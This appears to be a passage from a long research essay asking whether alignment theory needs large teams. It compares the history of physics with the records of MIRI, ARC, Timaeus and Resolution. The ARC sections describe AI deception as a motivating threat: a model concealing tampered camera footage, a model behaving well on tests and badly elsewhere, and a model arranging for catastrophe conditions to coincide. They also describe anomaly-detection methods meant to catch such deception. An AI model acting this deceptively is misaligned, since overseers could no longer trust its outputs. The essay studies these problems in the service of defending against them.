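After general relativity, Einstein tried to find a single theory of gravity and electromagnetism, working from the early 1920s until his death in 1955, usually with one or two assistants. He hoped the theory would also explain particles and quantum effects without the probabilities Born had introduced. He tried a fifth dimension, different geometries of space-time, and a metric that was not symmetric, but none of these produced a theory that other physicists accepted.

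Einstein spent seven or eight times as long on a unified field theory as on general relativity, with the same talent, more fame and a similar number of helpers. Lack of institutional support can't explain the failure. He directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin, which he ran from the study of his apartment, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, and from 1933 he had a research post in Princeton with no teaching duties.

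Einstein succeeded with gravity and failed with unification mostly because the problems were different. For gravity, he had a principle that excluded most candidate equations, Newton's law as a known limiting case, and an unexplained anomaly in Mercury's orbit. For unification, he had no comparable principle and no unexplained measurement that pointed to an answer. He also set aside the nuclear forces, which experimenters were discovering in those decades, and most of quantum mechanics. A larger group with the same priorities would probably have tried more geometries and had the same trouble choosing among them. Hermann Weyl, Arthur Eddington and Erwin Schrödinger also attempted unification and failed.

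Einstein's failure is well known because he was famous. Joas mentions a similar but little-known failure by Schrödinger, who around 1920 began an ambitious programme to generalise classical mechanics in light of general relativity and quantum theory. It came to nothing, and he published almost none of it. Historians learned of it only because he later became important enough for them to study his papers. Programmes abandoned by less prominent physicists have presumably been lost.

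### String theory before 1984

String theory began in the late 1960s as an attempt to explain the strong force, which binds atomic nuclei. By about 1974 most physicists had turned to a better theory of that force. The equations for strings also kept producing an unwanted massless particle. Joël Scherk and John Schwarz proposed that this particle was the carrier of gravity, and that strings might therefore describe all the forces. *The Early Years of String Theory* (Schwarz 2007), a personal history, treats this proposal as the central theme of the period up to 1984.

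For ten years only a few people pursued the idea. Most of the papers from 1976 to 1984 cited in *The Early History of String Theory and Supersymmetry* (2012) have two or three authors, and Scherk and Schwarz appear repeatedly. Schwarz held an untenured research post at Caltech through these years, and Scherk died in 1980.

Progress continued slowly. In 1976 Ferdinando Gliozzi, Scherk and David Olive conjectured that string theory has spacetime supersymmetry, which pairs each type of matter particle with a type of force-carrying particle. Schwarz notes in *String Theory Origins of Supersymmetry* that he and Michael Green proved it five years later. In contrast, physicists had needed about two months to show that the two versions of quantum mechanics were equivalent. A difference in difficulty may explain some of the gap, but one would also expect a five-year wait if a few people did the work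 one piece at a time.

In 1984 Green and Schwarz showed that certain string theories avoid anomalies, quantum effects that would have made them inconsistent. Hundreds of physicists then began working on string theory. Luis Alvarez-Gaumé and Edward Witten had published an analysis of gravitational anomalies earlier that year, so specialists other than Green and Schwarz had already made clear why such a result would matter.

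Green and Schwarz's work on string theory is the best example in physics of a small group keeping a neglected theory alive until others became interested. It is evidence against a threshold of about 20 people working at once, and it fits the view that fewer people can do the same work over a longer time. However, no experiment has since confirmed string theory. Their achievement was a consistent theory that attracted researchers, which is less than Einstein or Heisenberg achieved. Alignment theorists who worked without measurements could likewise end up with a growing field and no way of knowing whether its theory was true of real AI systems.

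### Whether relativity is an exception

The forum argument of June 2026 about who works on alignment led to a dispute over this history. One commenter thought theoretical alignment research was in a slump because developers had built capable AI by trial and error, without a theory of intelligence. Another extended this to every new science since at least the eighteenth century, saying that each had grown through trial and error guided by a narrow understanding and that abstract theory usually came much later.

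A critic offered general relativity as the main counterexample to a general claim by a commenter sceptical of theory, because Einstein derived it from principles and only then explained Mercury's orbit. The commenter replied that historians of physics know general relativity as the exception, which was why the commenter had said "usually", and that relativity as a whole started from inconsistencies that experiments exposed.

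Both sides simplified the history. Einstein did start from principles, but he had Mercury's orbit in mind for most of the years he worked on the theory, and he tested the 1913 version on it before the final version succeeded in explaining it. The trial-and-error account also fits general relativity badly. No new experiment led to the field equations, and astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for half a century without finding the cause.

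Someone else proposed a test that avoids arguing over what counts as a branch of science, which is to consider whether people could still have built something if experiments had been extremely expensive, and then whether they could have if theory had been. The commenter thought atomic bombs and stealth aircraft would have been possible with very costly experiments, perhaps at 10 to 100 times the price, but impossible without theory. The sceptic answered that nobody could calculate from first principles how readily a nucleus captures a neutron, so the bomb's designers had to measure it. The sceptic had also claimed that no developed theory of reactors existed when Enrico Fermi's team built the first working one in Chicago in 1942, but withdrew this after another commenter pointed out that the physicists already knew what would make a chain reaction grow and had invented control rods.

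The sceptic then asked whether alignment researchers now know more or less than nuclear physicists knew in 1940. They know less in at least one respect, because alignment has no agreed quantity comparable to the physicists' reproduction factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction grows if this factor exceeds 1, so the physicists knew what to measure and what the result would mean.

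If theory-first successes are rare, Einstein's example is weak evidence of what a typical small group can expect. Even so, alignment would not necessarily need a large theory group. Trial and error requires money for experiments, but hundreds of people in the field already run them. Their results could give a small number of theorists something to explain, as decades of spectroscopy did for Heisenberg.

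### Data and deadlines

Measurements let physicists drop mistakes quickly. One researcher with a table of spectral lines could find an error that might otherwise take several critics to catch. Schrödinger's first wave equation was relativistic, and he rejected it because it gave the wrong energies for hydrogen. A simpler version gave the right ones. In 1924 Bohr, Kramers and John Slater published a theory of how atoms emit and absorb light, and an experiment by Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger refuted it within about a year.

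But data did not always help. After 1905, three theories made different predictions of how an electron's mass grows with its speed. At half the speed of light, the predicted increases were about 12% (Abraham), 15% (Lorentz and Einstein) and 10% (Bucherer and Langevin). Walter Kaufmann announced that his measurements contradicted Einstein's prediction. Einstein reanalysed the measurements and kept his theory. According to Wróblewski, precise experiments settled the question in Einstein's favour only in 1914. Einstein was lucky that war stopped an expedition to observe the 1914 eclipse, because at the time he was predicting half the bending of starlight that his final theory gives.

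General relativity needed few measurements because it left little room for adjustment. Newton's law, the equal acceleration of falling bodies and the unexplained part of Mercury's orbital precession were enough. An alignment theory with as little room for adjustment might also need only a few good checks. ARC's work on estimating a network's average output already has such a check. For claims about how a system far more capable than people will behave, today's models provide only a limited test, much as weak gravity does for general relativity. A theory that is wrong about today's models is probably wrong altogether, but one that passes this test may still fail for the more capable system.

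Physicists could also be wrong without doing harm, as Einstein was for over two years with his mistaken theory. One commenter in the forum argument observed that understanding is most valuable when a solution has to work the first time, using the example of canned food. People learned by trial and error that sealing and heating preserves food, but someone who knew about germs would have immediately thought of boiling the can. If the first serious failure of a superhuman AI is irreversible, alignment needs theory more than physics did, and researchers have fewer chances to correct that theory.

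None of these physicists had a deadline. General relativity took eight years from the first idea, including nearly four in which Einstein hardly worked on it. Quantum mechanics came 25 years after Max Planck's first paper on quanta. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, but observers did not detect them until 2015.

More people could plausibly have finished quantum mechanics sooner because much of the work ran in parallel, whereas each stage of general relativity depended on the one before. Einstein had no reason to ask for Grossmann's tensors until he had tried describing gravity with a single number and seen it fail. Hilbert's competition may have saved a few weeks at the end, but ten more collaborators in 1911 would probably not have reduced four years to one. A funder with a deadline can work out how many people to hire by dividing the person-years required by the years available,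 but only if those people can share the work. Otherwise the theory takes a minimum time, and hiring more people late does little to shorten it.

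## What small alignment theory groups have produced

Theoretical alignment research now has enough history of its own to test the claim. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ran an agent foundations programme from 2013 to 2024, and Christiano founded ARC in 2021. Each had roughly a dozen staff or fewer when it produced its main theoretical results.

### MIRI's agent foundations programme

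MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for years it mostly wrote about the risks of advanced AI. According to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, MIRI turned to full-time technical research in 2013. Its agent foundations agenda dealt with idealised reasoners, and included the question of how a system could reason reliably about computations similar to its own.

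MIRI's tax filings, which ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects, give its total spending, including administration and communications.

| Years | Spending per year | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | $0.7–0.9 million | Start of agent foundations research |
| 2015–2016 | $1.7–1.8 million | Agent foundations, including logical induction |
| 2017–2018 | $2.1–3.7 million | Start of a separate, engineering-heavy programme |
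| 2019–2020 | $6.1–7.7 million | Engineering-heavy programme at its largest |
| 2021–2023 | $5.3–6.9 million | Smaller research programmes and a search for new plans |
| 2024 | $6.5 million | Policy and communications; end of the agent foundations team |

MIRI paid about $945,000 in salaries in 2016, enough for 13 people at the $70,000 that Nate Soares, then the executive director, earned. Some of the staff were administrators. MIRI later grew, and Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists 32 employees at the end of 2022, though many did not work on agent foundations.

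### Logical induction

The programme's main result is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so a provable statement must have probability 1. But someone who has not computed the trillionth digit of π should assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that it is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a general account of which probabilities are reasonable before a reasoner has had time to work out the answer.

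"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and each day the reasoner sets prices between $0 and $1. Traders are reasonably fast algorithms that look at the prices and decide what to buy or sell. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

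This one condition rules out many kinds of bad reasoning. Suppose the reasoner considers a new digit of π each day and always prices "this digit is a 7" at 50 cents. A trader who sells one share a day takes in 50 cents and pays out $1 about one day in ten, so they make an average of 40 cents a day. The criterion therefore requires the price to move towards 10 cents, unless some fast method predicts the digits better. If the prices of a statement and its negation kept adding up to 90 cents, a trader could buy both every day and gain 10 cents each time, because exactly one of them pays $1.

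Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this criterion. Each day it combines a growing list of traders into one, limits their losses, and finds prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Its guarantees apply only in the long run, so its probabilities on any particular day could still be poor.

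Logical induction is the kind of result agent foundations researchers were looking for, a precise definition of an informal idea. Like Turing's definition of computation, it has many of the consequences people would want from one. But Turing's definition immediately settled a question logicians already considered important, and logical induction did not settle any comparable question about AI.

### Two assessments of the same research

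In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed five results that MIRI considered its best from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisors, including Christiano, and eight outside academics took part, and a programme officer spent about 100 hours studying the research agenda. Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisors thought the five results together were about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

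MIRI spent about $2.5 million in those 18 months. If the advisors were right, it seems to have produced far less than its proportional share. But the money also paid for administration and research outside the review, and Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff. MIRI had also predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers would be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for.

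The advisors also doubted the choice of problem. They strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, and AI has since developed largely through deep learning. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 for one year, partly because so few others worked on these risks and partly because it was unsure of its own judgement. It decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. MIRI (2016) still expected the smaller grant to help it double its research team.

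A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a new grant of $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) attributes the decision largely to an outstanding machine learning researcher's very favourable review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical overall, but now saw a stronger case that MIRI's work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) calls the grant by far the largest contribution MIRI had received. In 2019, Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million over two years.

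Logical induction was one of the five results in the 2016 review. MIRI had not yet written it up, so only Christiano and the programme officer had assessed it, after a presentation. The funder's opinion therefore changed largely because a different person read one of those results. A judgement that a small theory group has produced little can likewise be wrong because of who assessed the work.

The reviews also point to a disadvantage of working in a tiny field, where few researchers are experienced enough to supervise newcomers or check their work. Open Philanthropy struggled to find people with the right background, and one technically impressive paper had only one outside reviewer. Open Philanthropy's advisors also thought that a supervised graduate student would have produced substantially more than an unsupervised one. This agrees with Waldinger's finding that students suffered more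 than established professors when good mathematicians left.

### Growth and closure

Soares told Open Philanthropy in 2016 that a budget of $3–4 million a year would pay for 9 core researchers and 4–8 supporting ones. MIRI spent that much in 2018 and about twice as much in 2020. By then most of its effort went into the engineering-heavy programme, which its leaders had lost hope in by the end of that year.

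This growth is not good evidence about scale because the larger group did not continue the same research. MIRI also kept much of its work private for fear of speeding up dangerous AI, but an employee's comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) suggest that the unpublished work was not successful. The employee says a research push in 2020 and 2021 was ambitious, involved many people and produced essentially nothing. In the employee's experience, smaller and clearer projects succeed more often than larger or vaguer ones.

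The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus or sponsoring it as an independent group. In a later update, MIRI (2024) judged that alignment research, its own and the wider field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". MIRI turned to persuading policymakers and the public that governments should suspend frontier AI research.

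Lack of money does not explain the decision, since MIRI ended 2023 with net assets of $19.7 million. A reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) asked why MIRI would stop sponsoring work on problems it thought someone needed to solve, when the benefit of a pause is the extra time for research. The closure also took time away from research. Abram Demski, one of the team's researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the decision process, grant applications and job search had taken up much of the first half of the year.

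The same MIRI employee defends the team as a clear success because many of its ideas have become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. Some evidence supports this. MIRI's researchers helped introduce the term "corrigibility" for an AI's willingness to accept correction, and ARC now considers it part of the best current plans for what to align an AI to. Arb Research's 2025 review lists several agendas that continue MIRI's lines of work. Open Philanthropy's advisors and decision-makers also agreed that MIRI deserved support for its early work explaining the alignment problem.

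These are real contributions, but the defence and MIRI's own criticism can both be true. Researchers can adopt a group's concepts and questions without having a method that makes AI safe. Widespread use of those concepts counts against the claim that a small group produces almost nothing, but it does not show that the group was on course to finish a theory before it was needed.

### ARC's path to a measurable goal

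ARC has been smaller than MIRI. Intellispect's *Alignment Research Center* lists 8 employees at the end of 2022 and expenses of $1.4 million for that year. These figures cover more than theory, because ARC also tested frontier models for dangerous capabilities, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*. Total expenses for 2024 are also a poor measure of research costs, because they include a $4.5 million grant that ARC made to another organization, according to Grantable's *Alignment Research Center*. McAleese counted 4 people at ARC in 2025.

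ARC first became known for its work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a visiting physicist's account, gives an example similar to Christiano's story of the tampered cameras. The model knows the footage is false, and its developers need a way to get it to reveal this.

One possible solution, which ARC calls mechanistic anomaly detection, is to explain why a model normally gives good answers, then check whether the same explanation applies to a new answer. If the new answer looks good for a different reason, such as tampering, the system raises an alarm. The method requires explanations of neural networks that a computer can use, and networks are far too complicated for full proofs of their behaviour.

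ARC therefore turned to heuristic arguments, which give a best estimate without proving it. A typical step is to presume that two quantities are independent until someone finds a connection between them. When an estimate is badly wrong, ARC expects the error to have a structural reason, which a better argument can include. It calls this expectation the no-coincidence principle.

ARC then worked on estimating the probability of rare outputs. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods that look inside a model estimate these probabilities better than simple random sampling does. In 2025 ARC made competing with sampling its general goal. Eric Neyman's *Competing with sampling* (2025) acknowledges that ARC's earlier work had no particular benchmark for deciding whether a method was good enough.

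### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any kind of neural network, some mechanistic method can estimate average outputs at least as well as random sampling. The main requirement for a "mechanistic" method is that it never assumes untested inputs behave like tested ones, though ARC has no formal definition of the term.

Suppose a rough argument gives 0 as a network's average output, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. If there are about a million possible inputs and the mechanistic method has found no structural reason for the 1s, it estimates only 0.0001, because it corrects its estimate for just those 100 inputs. This seems perverse, but it guards against a deceptive model that behaves well on every test and badly elsewhere. To reach the right answer, the method needs an explanation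 of why the network outputs 1.

More precisely, let M(c, x) be the network's output, where c is a context, x is a random input, and μ(c) is the average output over all x in that context. The estimator G receives the network's parameters, the context and an explanation of the network's structure that is at most about as long as the parameters. For any tolerance ε, it must run in about the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times, and its error must satisfy

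E_c[(G − μ(c))²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M(c, x)],

where E_c is an average over random contexts and Var_x is the variance over inputs. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples. With ε at 0.01, for example, G has to be as accurate as 10,000 samples at about the same cost.

Neyman's first version of the principle had no contexts, so the explanation could have contained the network's average output, which G would then copy. Contexts prevent this. A short explanation cannot list the answers for every possible context, so it has to describe something more general about how the network works. A further version requires a second algorithm to find the explanation during training, using computation comparable to that of the training itself.

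ARC aims only to match sampling in every case because some networks are effectively random, and understanding them gives little advantage. It expects the same methods to do much better than sampling when a network has a lot of structure. Neyman illustrates this with a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions are all true. If each has a one-in-a-million chance and they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

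10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this probability. Someone who understood the structure could estimate each condition separately, with about 3 million runs in total.

The calculation holds only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the chance of a catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than calculated. A model planning a catastrophe might well make them coincide. ARC's Mike Winer therefore describes the aim as breaking a network into simple pieces that cannot conspire.

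### An estimator that beats sampling

ARC's clearest success so far is with multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights, then applies a simple function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, describes a method that six people developed for estimating the average output of such a network when its weights are random.

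The first layer shows how this can work without running the network. Suppose a neuron has two independent standard normal inputs, with weights 3 and 4. Their weighted sum is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. Setting negative values to zero gives an average of 5/√(2π), or about 2.0.

The next layer is harder because its inputs are no longer normally distributed or independent. ARC's method tracks cumulants, a family of statistics that includes means, variances and measures of how several neurons vary together. It uses the cumulants of one layer to estimate those of the next, until it reaches the output. Keeping more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but requires more computation.

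To reach an error of about ε on a network with n neurons in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while ARC's best method takes time proportional to n/ε². At a fixed depth, ARC's method is therefore faster once the network is wide enough. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it outperformed sampling across a ten-million-fold range of compute, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations. Its advantage was even larger for rare outputs, where it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could usefully measure, with an error below 30%.

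However, these networks were untrained. The method starts by assuming that each layer's values are close to normally distributed, and in a trained network the departures from this may matter most. It also scales worse with depth than sampling does, and it often takes longer in practice because ARC has not optimised the code for real hardware. ARC used a version of the method to train one small network to imitate another, but it did not outperform ordinary training.

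ARC has found estimators for several other random problems, described together in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. Outside researchers have also begun to use its ideas. Dunbar (2025) proposed a type of network for testing one of ARC's conjectures in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms. One entrant, Henry (2026), worked on much deeper networks in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, using an AI model to propose the experiments and write the code. This is more outside use than most alignment theory gets, but it comes from researchers, not from companies that train frontier models.

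### What ARC has not solved

To handle a trained network, ARC needs to identify the structure that training creates and give it to an estimator in a useful form. Winer acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand a single nontrivial example of this. Winer thinks that good toy examples would be a major advance, and that continued failure to find them would be a serious warning sign. In 2025 ARC had made substantial progress on two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer, but it had not solved even that case.

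Mechanistic anomaly detection is further behind. Nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and Winer cannot explain how it would work. Some colleagues are more optimistic, but ARC has mostly set it aside. This is a large gap because the estimator for random networks does not solve the original problem of a model whose outputs conceal information it contains.

ARC's methods also need to handle real data, whose distribution nobody can write down exactly. Winer says ARC now sees this as a series of manageable technical questions but has spent very little time on them. ARC has done even less work on deciding what an AI should be aligned to. Winer calls this the most neglected part of the agenda and says few people understand both ARC's methods and the wider alignment problem well enough to work on it.

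A more basic obstacle is that, in the worst case, studying a finished network may be hopeless. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs, and a model's weights might hide its workings in the same way. ARC plans to avoid this problem by recording structure as training creates it, but it has not shown that this works.

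### Timaeus and singular learning theory

Timaeus, a nonprofit that started in 2023 and later joined Resolution, took its mathematics from an existing theory. The statistician Sumio Watanabe had spent years developing singular learning theory, which covers models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. In a simplified form, it gives each possible solution a score

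F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average error and λ, the learning coefficient, measures its effective complexity. Bayesian learning favours the solution with the lowest score.

Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has an error of 0.09 and a λ of 60. With 10,000 examples, their scores are about 1,092 and 1,453, and learning favours the simple solution because its score is lower. With 100,000 examples, the scores are about 10,115 and 9,691, so learning favours the complex solution. The theory predicts that a model may switch fairly abruptly between solutions as it receives more data.

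Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tested a related idea in 2024 by estimating the learning coefficient of small transformers during training. The estimates divided training into stages, most of which coincided with changes in the networks' behaviour or internal structure. This is progress towards an understanding of how structure forms, which ARC lacks. But Watanabe's theory describes Bayesian learning, and developers train networks differently, so the link between the theory and actual training rests partly on experiments. Detecting a stage in training also falls far short of ensuring that a model is safe.

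Timaeus shows that a small group can make faster progress when useful mathematics already exists, as Einstein did after Grossmann introduced him to tensor calculus. Timaeus's headcount does not reflect the time Watanabe spent developing the theory the group uses.

### Why progress has been slow

Size alone does not explain the changes in these groups' output well. MIRI published logical induction in a year when it spent $1.8 million, and it produced nothing as well known when it spent four times as much. Neyman wrote in 2025 that ARC's theoretical progress was the fastest since 2022, when its staff was at least as large. Neyman mostly credits the more specific goal, although better AI tools may also have helped.

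The history of ARC's estimator supports this. ARC described the basic method in 2022 but found the details that made it accurate only after deciding to compete with sampling. It already had the people and the main idea but lacked a precise problem with a clear test of success. This is one case, but it is the closest thing in the field to a comparison in which the goal changed while the size of the group stayed the same.

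MIRI's choice of problem probably also explains much of its record. Its researchers looked for definitions of ideal reasoning that didn't have to explain any result from AI practice. Open Philanthropy's advisors doubted that solving these problems would be crucial. Ten more people on the same agenda might have produced more theorems without making them more relevant to neural networks.

The lack of experiments made this harder to correct. Open Philanthropy was concerned in 2016 that almost nobody at MIRI had practical experience with machine learning. ARC can compare an estimator's results with sampling, and Timaeus can check its predictions against real training runs. But engineering work was not enough by itself, since MIRI's engineering-heavy programme also failed.

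Small size helps explain what these groups have left undone. ARC has identified problems that it believes it could solve but has not had time for, and some of them require too much background to hand to outsiders. Additional trained people could start on these problems now. This is evidence that a small group works on fewer problems, but not that groups below some minimum size produce little.

MIRI judged that research had gone too slowly to meet the deadline set by AI progress. Eleven years is not long for foundational work. String theory took ten years to go from Scherk and Schwarz's proposal to wide acceptance, and quantum computing grew slowly for more than twenty. If AI were advancing more slowly, the same record might have looked like a reasonable start.

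Slow progress cannot show whether there is a minimum scale, because it has other possible explanations. Suppose a complete theory requires 300 person-years. Six people would supply 60 of them in ten years, so the theory would be four-fifths unfinished even if output were proportional to the number of researchers. It would also be unfinished if the problem were badly chosen or impossible to solve. Telling these explanations apart would require a much larger group that had worked on similar problems for a similar time, and alignment theory has never had one.

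Logical induction and ARC's estimator are partial results, but they came from groups of well under 20 theorists, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a group needs about 20 to produce anything substantial. Neither group has produced a theory that developers can use to align a model, so producing one could still require a minimum size. ARC may soon provide a better test. *Returning to ARC* describes plans for rapid growth and a significant chance of finding out within 6–12 months if the approach is going to fail. If a larger ARC solves the learned-structure problem that the smaller one has not solved, scale will be a more plausible explanation for the difference, though ARC's increasing use of AI will make the effects of scale and AI hard to separate.

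## Researchers' arguments for and against larger groups

ARC is a small group that plans to grow, whereas Resolution was intended to be large from the start. Researchers from Timaeus and UK AISI's alignment team launched Resolution in June 2026 under the name Sequent and aim to have 40–80 full-time staff within two years. Geoffrey Irving, previously UK AISI's chief scientist, leads it.

Resolution has since received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the work needs. The base alone is about twice MIRI's total spending from 2013 to 2024. The grant announcement lists compute and "a critical mass of world-class researchers" as the two main ingredients for fast progress. It gives no number for the critical mass, so the staffing target is the best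 guide to what the founders have in mind.

Three years earlier, Nate Soares of MIRI had argued that adding alignment researchers saves little time. He and Resolution's founders agree that alignment needs new theory, but disagree about whether theorists speed up one another's work.

### Resolution's case for scale

Resolution begins by observing that no large organisation had focused on alignment theory, and that none of the small ones had changed how companies build frontier models. Both observations fit the record, but they are weak evidence that size was the obstacle, since the small groups might have been too young or have chosen the wrong problems. Access to models may matter too. Irving played an important early part in establishing reinforcement learning from human feedback while working at OpenAI and DeepMind, which train frontier models.

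The main argument for larger groups is that work in different areas of research can be combined. The founders don't think any single approach is very likely to succeed, but they expect a partial success in one area to fill a gap left by a partial success in another. The five areas that interest them are scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors), learning theory, heuristic arguments, game theory, and personas (simple patterns underlying a model's behaviour).

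Debate between AI systems is one example. A theorist might prove that honesty is the best strategy when both debaters play as well as possible. The proof is useless if practical training never gets the systems to play that way, and researchers may be able to use learning theory to find out whether it does. In the other direction, researchers might use singular learning theory to identify when in training an intervention has the most effect, but not to decide which behaviour to aim for. Work on scalable oversight could supply that target.

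Suppose each of two research areas has a 10% chance of solving the problem alone and a 40% chance of a partial success. If their results are never combined, the chance that at least one area solves it is 19%. If two partial successes can be combined into a full solution half the time, the chance rises to 27%. Five areas form ten such pairs, so the gain could be larger.

This is a good reason to keep several areas in contact, but the gain depends more on the number of areas than on the number of people. Five areas with three people each would have the same ten pairs of areas with a staff of 15. The size of the gain is also a forecast. The founders' main example is their own experience of working together at Timaeus and UK AISI, which they present as a reason for joining forces, not as a finished result.

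They also argue that separate organisations exchange ideas too slowly. If groups share ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they get about six exchanges, while colleagues who talk every week get more than 150. The history of physics supports the value of fast exchange, but not the need for a single employer, since the founders of quantum mechanics worked in several cities. Many of the co-authors whose loss hurt the scientists Waldinger studied also worked at other universities. Resolution itself combines a large office in Berkeley with researchers who work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

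The argument about shared costs comes closest to showing a true minimum scale. Resolution expects AI developers to withhold some of their best models from general release and share them only with organisations that have invested heavily in security. Suppose adequate security costs $2 million a year, whatever the organisation's size. A group with a $2 million budget would have nothing left for research, while an organisation of 60 would pay about $33,000 per person. Groups below some budget would then have no access to these models.

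However, this would be a minimum for using particular tools, so it matters for theoretical research only as much as the tools do. Small groups might also share one secure facility. The founders hope to share their own automated research tools with other organisations, but they don't know whether the security requirements will allow it.

Finally, a large organisation gives funders a single recipient, which makes it easier to spend a lot of money quickly but doesn't necessarily make each researcher more productive. Coefficient Giving confirmed its grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation. Resolution's founders acknowledge that this puts smaller organisations at a disadvantage, and they will pass on a small part of the grant to people working elsewhere.

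### A large organisation made of small groups

Resolution credits small alignment teams with research focus, opinionated leadership, distinct cultures and low coordination costs. To keep these strengths, it will have a federated structure in which a handful of research directors have substantial control over direction, culture and hiring in their own areas. With five directors, a staff of 40–80 would give each 8–16 people, including support staff. MIRI was about that size when it published logical induction. In Kenna and Berche's model, an applied mathematics group starts to split into subgroups at a similar size, about 12 people.

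The founders are therefore betting that several small groups will do better with a shared office, shared security and shared money, not that 60 theorists should work on one problem. This is much weaker than claiming that a group of ten can achieve little, and the federated structure would make little sense if the founders believed the stronger claim.

A large organisation also risks becoming too uniform. Resolution's founders decided against joining an AI company partly because they think safety research in the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. They worry that the same could happen at their own organisation, and hope to prevent it by building variety into the culture early. They also stayed outside so that they would be free to raise the alarm if they find only obstacles, though a group of four can be just as independent. The Anthropic co-founder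 Jack Clark also values this independence, and writes in *Import AI 461* that it would let such organisations warn people about dangerous work at the frontier companies.

A large group may be hard to staff. Resolution says that a shortage of experienced researchers already limits how much money the field can use, and that its own hiring may make the shortage worse for others. It launched with people who already worked on alignment, so it did not enlarge the field at first. It may attract theorists from other subjects later, since it pays well above academic norms and its leaders are well known.

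In the meantime, it does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and the founders admit that this may reduce those people's opportunities. Waldinger's findings about students suggest that this loss of opportunities could be serious. If the best supervisors in a small field stop supervising, the field could shrink even while its largest organisation grows.

### Soares on stacking

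Soares argued in 2023 that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack". Researchers stack if a team four times as large finishes the job in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new person with the vision to lead alignment research sets off in a new direction. He named Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy, and thought none of them noticeably sped up the others. He thought assistants and operational support might make one of them about twice as fast. He had tried several ways to get such people to lead research in the same direction, without success.

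He illustrated the problem with a toy model in which every leader's approach would eventually work, but only after 30 years of study. The first person starts in year 0 and finishes in year 30. Someone who starts on a different path in year 5 would finish in year 35, after the problem has been solved. Adding a hundred more people, each on a different path, would not bring the solution any sooner. If support doubles the first person's speed, the solution arrives in year 15, but further hiring does not speed it up.

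This result depends on every path taking equally long. Soares acknowledges that real paths differ in length, and that adding people therefore saves some time, though not in proportion to their number. The table shows the expected years until the first success if everyone starts at once on a separate path.

| People | Every path takes 30 years | Any length from 10 to 50 years is equally likely | Success is equally likely at any moment, after 30 years on average |
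|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 18 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 13.6 | 3 |
| 40 | 30 | 11 | 0.75 |

The middle column is more realistic than the last because it includes a minimum time. In it, the first few extra people save many years, while going from 10 people to 40 saves less than three. The last column uses an assumption proposed by one reader, under which separate paths save as much time as perfect stacking would. That assumption allows someone to complete a theory in the first month, which doesn't resemble the history of general relativity or Fermat's Last Theorem.

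Some research paths may also fail. If each path takes 30 years and has a 10% chance of working, one person has a 10% chance of success and ten people on different paths have a 65% chance, but success still takes 30 years.

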